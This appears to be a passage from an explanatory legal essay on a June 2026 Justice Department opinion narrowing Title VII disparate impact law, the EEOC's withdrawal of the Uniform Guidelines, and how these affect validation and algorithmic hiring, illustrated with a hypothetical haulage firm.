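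The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same change in employment law. The comparison is partly sound, because Congress wrote both statutes in terms of results and both can lead decision-makers to think about race. But drawing districts to give a racial group a majority means sorting voters by race, whereas an employer can usually reduce a disparity without sorting anyone by race, by dropping a useless test. The office's seemingly strongest quotation, about a "tension" between Title VII and a colour-blind Constitution, comes from another voting case, *Allen v. Milligan*, and the office added the words "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in square brackets.

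### The three changes in the June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel relies on the principle that, when a statute can reasonably be read in two ways, a court should choose the reading that avoids a constitutional problem. On that basis, it interprets each step of a disparate impact claim in the employer's favour, but does not ask courts to strike down the disparate impact provisions.

The largest change is to business necessity, which would require the employer to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection methods such as aptitude tests, criminal background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas would be presumed job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could be unlawful. The office cites an 1819 case in which Chief Justice Marshall observed that "necessary" often means no more than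 convenient or useful.

This presumption is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to persuade the court that its practice is job related. The proposed standard is weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*, which Congress passed the Act partly to undo. The office's list also includes the two kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court ruled against in *Griggs*, a diploma and aptitude tests. The office responds that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. That is plausible, given the company's history of segregation, but the Court decided *Griggs* on the basis that nobody had proved such intent.

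To prove causation, the claimant would have to identify a specific practice and show, from the first court filing onwards, that this practice produced the disparity, rather than "external factors" or the employer's other practices. Much of this is already law, but it is difficult to decide what counts as external. The haulage firm could argue that its gap exists because fewer women have licences, which it did not cause. By that argument, Duke Power could have blamed North Carolina's segregated schools. A better test is what would happen without the practice. If the firm dropped its preference for licence holders, it would hire 30 men and 30 women, so the preference causes the gap.

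The office also omits Congress's exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis. Applicants rejected by a model with hundreds of inputs are among those most likely to need that exception.

Under the last change, the claimant would have to prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's own assessment would prevail. The office reasons that an employer that rejects an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the disparity, while one that rejects a more expensive alternative probably wanted to save money.

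That follows *Albemarle*, where the Court treated a good alternative as evidence of pretext. But the office has to add "an equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the statute, because Congress did not write those words. The Act refers instead to the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*. The office can cite *Watson*, decided a year before *Wards Cove*, which has similar language about cost, though only four justices supported that part.

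### The attack on validation

The office also concluded that the validation standards in the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful. It counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer and mentions a popular 192-page handbook on them. In the office's view, the expense of meeting them discourages employers from trying new ways of hiring and tempts them to balance their workforce by race instead.

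The office adds that requiring validation only for practices with an adverse impact does not help, because employers often cannot know whether a practice has one until they compare groups, and almost every practice affects some group.

The complaint about cost is fair, especially for an employer with 60 recruits a year. But most of the office's examples of excessive detail are things any reader of a statistical study would want, such as a full description of the criteria used to judge performance, and the averages and standard deviations of the scores. Albemarle lost partly because its study lacked a full description of the criteria. Shorter rules would meet the objection about cost. Presuming that every test is job related goes much further, because the employer then has no reason to do a study.

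Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by CBS News, said the opinion would allow businesses "to hire based on performance". Employers could already do this, but the opinion would remove the need to show that a selection method has anything to do with performance.

### The former officials' reply

On 1 July 2026, former equal-employment officials, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The officials argue that Title VII has covered more than motive since 1964, because it also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the Justice Department relies heavily on Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignores the majority, which had already worked out how an employer can comply with both halves of the statute.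 They also say the department offers no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race.

The officials have much the better case on the text of the statute, but the evidence is less one-sided. In *Ricci*, New Haven did what the department fears employers will do, and Congress banned race-adjusted test scores in 1991 because a federal agency was producing them. Still, the Court stopped New Haven under the existing law, and a few examples do not show how employers usually respond. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that employers have usually responded by examining their selection criteria more rigorously. Neither side has produced figures that would settle the point.

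The officials describe disparate impact as one of the few legal checks on automated hiring, and fear that the opinion would let employers use untested tools. Burrows (2026) adds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

### What the opinion leaves in place

The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026), and it leaves Title VII unchanged. Workers and applicants can still bring their own disparate impact claims, and judges must follow the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). State agencies and private claimants can also rely on state law, which is stricter than Title VII in states such as California.

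Even so, private claimants now have less help. They usually lack the EEOC's power to demand an employer's records before a lawsuit. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), expects challenges to disparate impact liability based on the department's arguments. A claimant may therefore have to defend the constitutionality of Title VII as well as prove a case against the employer.

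The office expressly left age claims aside because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification like race. An employer sued by older workers would still have to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, whereas under the department's reading an employer sued over race or sex would start with a presumption in its favour. Oddly, age claims, which have the weakest American protection against disparate impact, would be better protected at this step than race or sex claims.

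The argument also applies poorly to sex, because the Supreme Court lets government distinguish between men and women more readily than between races. A law that makes employers take sex into account is therefore easier to defend. The office argues almost entirely about race but applies its conclusions to all of Title VII.

### The Uniform Guidelines in December 2026

The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the interpretive part, which includes the validation standards, without first asking for public comments. It planned to issue the final rule in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Repealing the requirement to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity will take longer, because the agency must propose the repeal and invite comments. The White House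 has received the withdrawal for review, according to Law360, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

Until one takes effect, the Guidelines remain in force at the EEOC. The EEOC has stated that its withdrawal would not affect the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines in 1978, so those agencies can continue to apply them. One of these agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules with effect from 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection methods.

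The EEOC has acted faster on other guidance. In July it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, although the Supreme Court decisions that permit some voluntary plans still stand. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised a similar EEOC warning about background checks.

Employers may miss the Guidelines more than they expect, because the Guidelines gave them an accepted way to prove business necessity. The defence itself is in the statute and will survive. Courts may continue to use the same validation principles, which rest on *Albemarle* and on decades of work by psychologists, so employers that discard their validation studies could still need them in court.

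### The licence under two readings

The haulage firm's preference for licence holders has a disparate impact on women, so whether it is lawful depends on what business necessity means. The table compares the strict reading in *Lanning*, which requires the minimum qualifications needed to do the job, with the reading in the June 2026 opinion.

| Practice | Strict reading | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
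| Preferring licence holders as lorry drivers | Could fail, because the firm already trains people without a licence | Passes |
| Preferring licence holders in the accounts office | Fails | Might pass, if the firm can suggest a plausible link |
| Scoring applicants with a model that predicts how long they will stay | Fails unless the score reflects a minimum the job requires | Probably passes |

Under the strict reading, the 25 applicants who have no licence but would drive well are a problem for the firm, because they show that a good driver need not already have a licence when applying. They hardly matter under the lenient reading, since licence holders are more likely to drive well and it is therefore rational to prefer them.

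The women could then propose the work sample, which pays for itself if each poor driver costs the firm at least $10,500. If the firm's accountant puts that cost at $8,000 and the women's expert puts it at $13,000, it is debatable whether the work sample pays for itself, so the firm wins under the opinion.

The accounts office is the more worrying case. Getting a lorry licence requires studying and passing a test, so the manager could say that having one shows diligence. No study supports this claim, and the Guidelines would have required the firm to produce one. Under the opinion, the women would have to show that the link is not even plausible.

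The office did not mention algorithms, but its standard would make their use easy to defend. Barocas and Selbst feared that Title VII might permit almost any model that predicts its target. Under the department's reading, it would also permit many untested models, because the presumption applies before the employer has produced any evidence of accuracy.

### Removing bias before and after a model is used

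Under *Ricci*, the timing of a change made to reduce a model's disparities affects whether the change is lawful. The Court objected to discarding results after candidates had relied on them. Frank Ricci, for example, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbour to record the textbooks and had studied for many hours a day. But the Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test.

Suppose the haulage firm's model selects 34 men and 26 women in March. Before sending out the letters, the firm notices the ratio of 0.76 and reruns the model with no weight on the licence. Some men who would have been hired are now rejected because too many of the people selected were men. Under *Ricci*, the firm needs a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case, and the ratio does not provide one. The licence predicts good driving, so the firm would struggle to show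 that the licence is not job related. It would have a better case if a trial had shown that the work sample identifies good drivers at least as well at an acceptable cost.

If the firm instead adopts the work sample in April, for people who have not yet applied, nobody loses a result. The same is true if it retrains a model, or chooses the fairer of two, before using it. Hiring software often runs all year, with no clear line between one test and the next, so an employer would be wise to apply each new version only to later applicants and leave earlier decisions unchanged. Section 703(l) still forbids separate cut-offs for men and women at any stage.

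The Justice Department's opinion casts doubt on even the earlier changes. The office asserts that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who picks the model with the smaller racial gap discriminates against the group that would have done better under the other model. The office cites a sentence in *Callais* about government decisions and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither overrules what the majority wrote in *Ricci* about designing a test.

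The assertion is also hard to reconcile with the office's own third step, which makes an employer liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. When a claimant proposes such an alternative, the employer must therefore be allowed to adopt it because it has less disparate impact. It would be strange if the employer broke the law by finding the same alternative itself. A cautious employer might still decide that it is safest not to compare groups at all. A haulage firm that made no comparison would never discover that a third of its female applicants without a licence would make good drivers.
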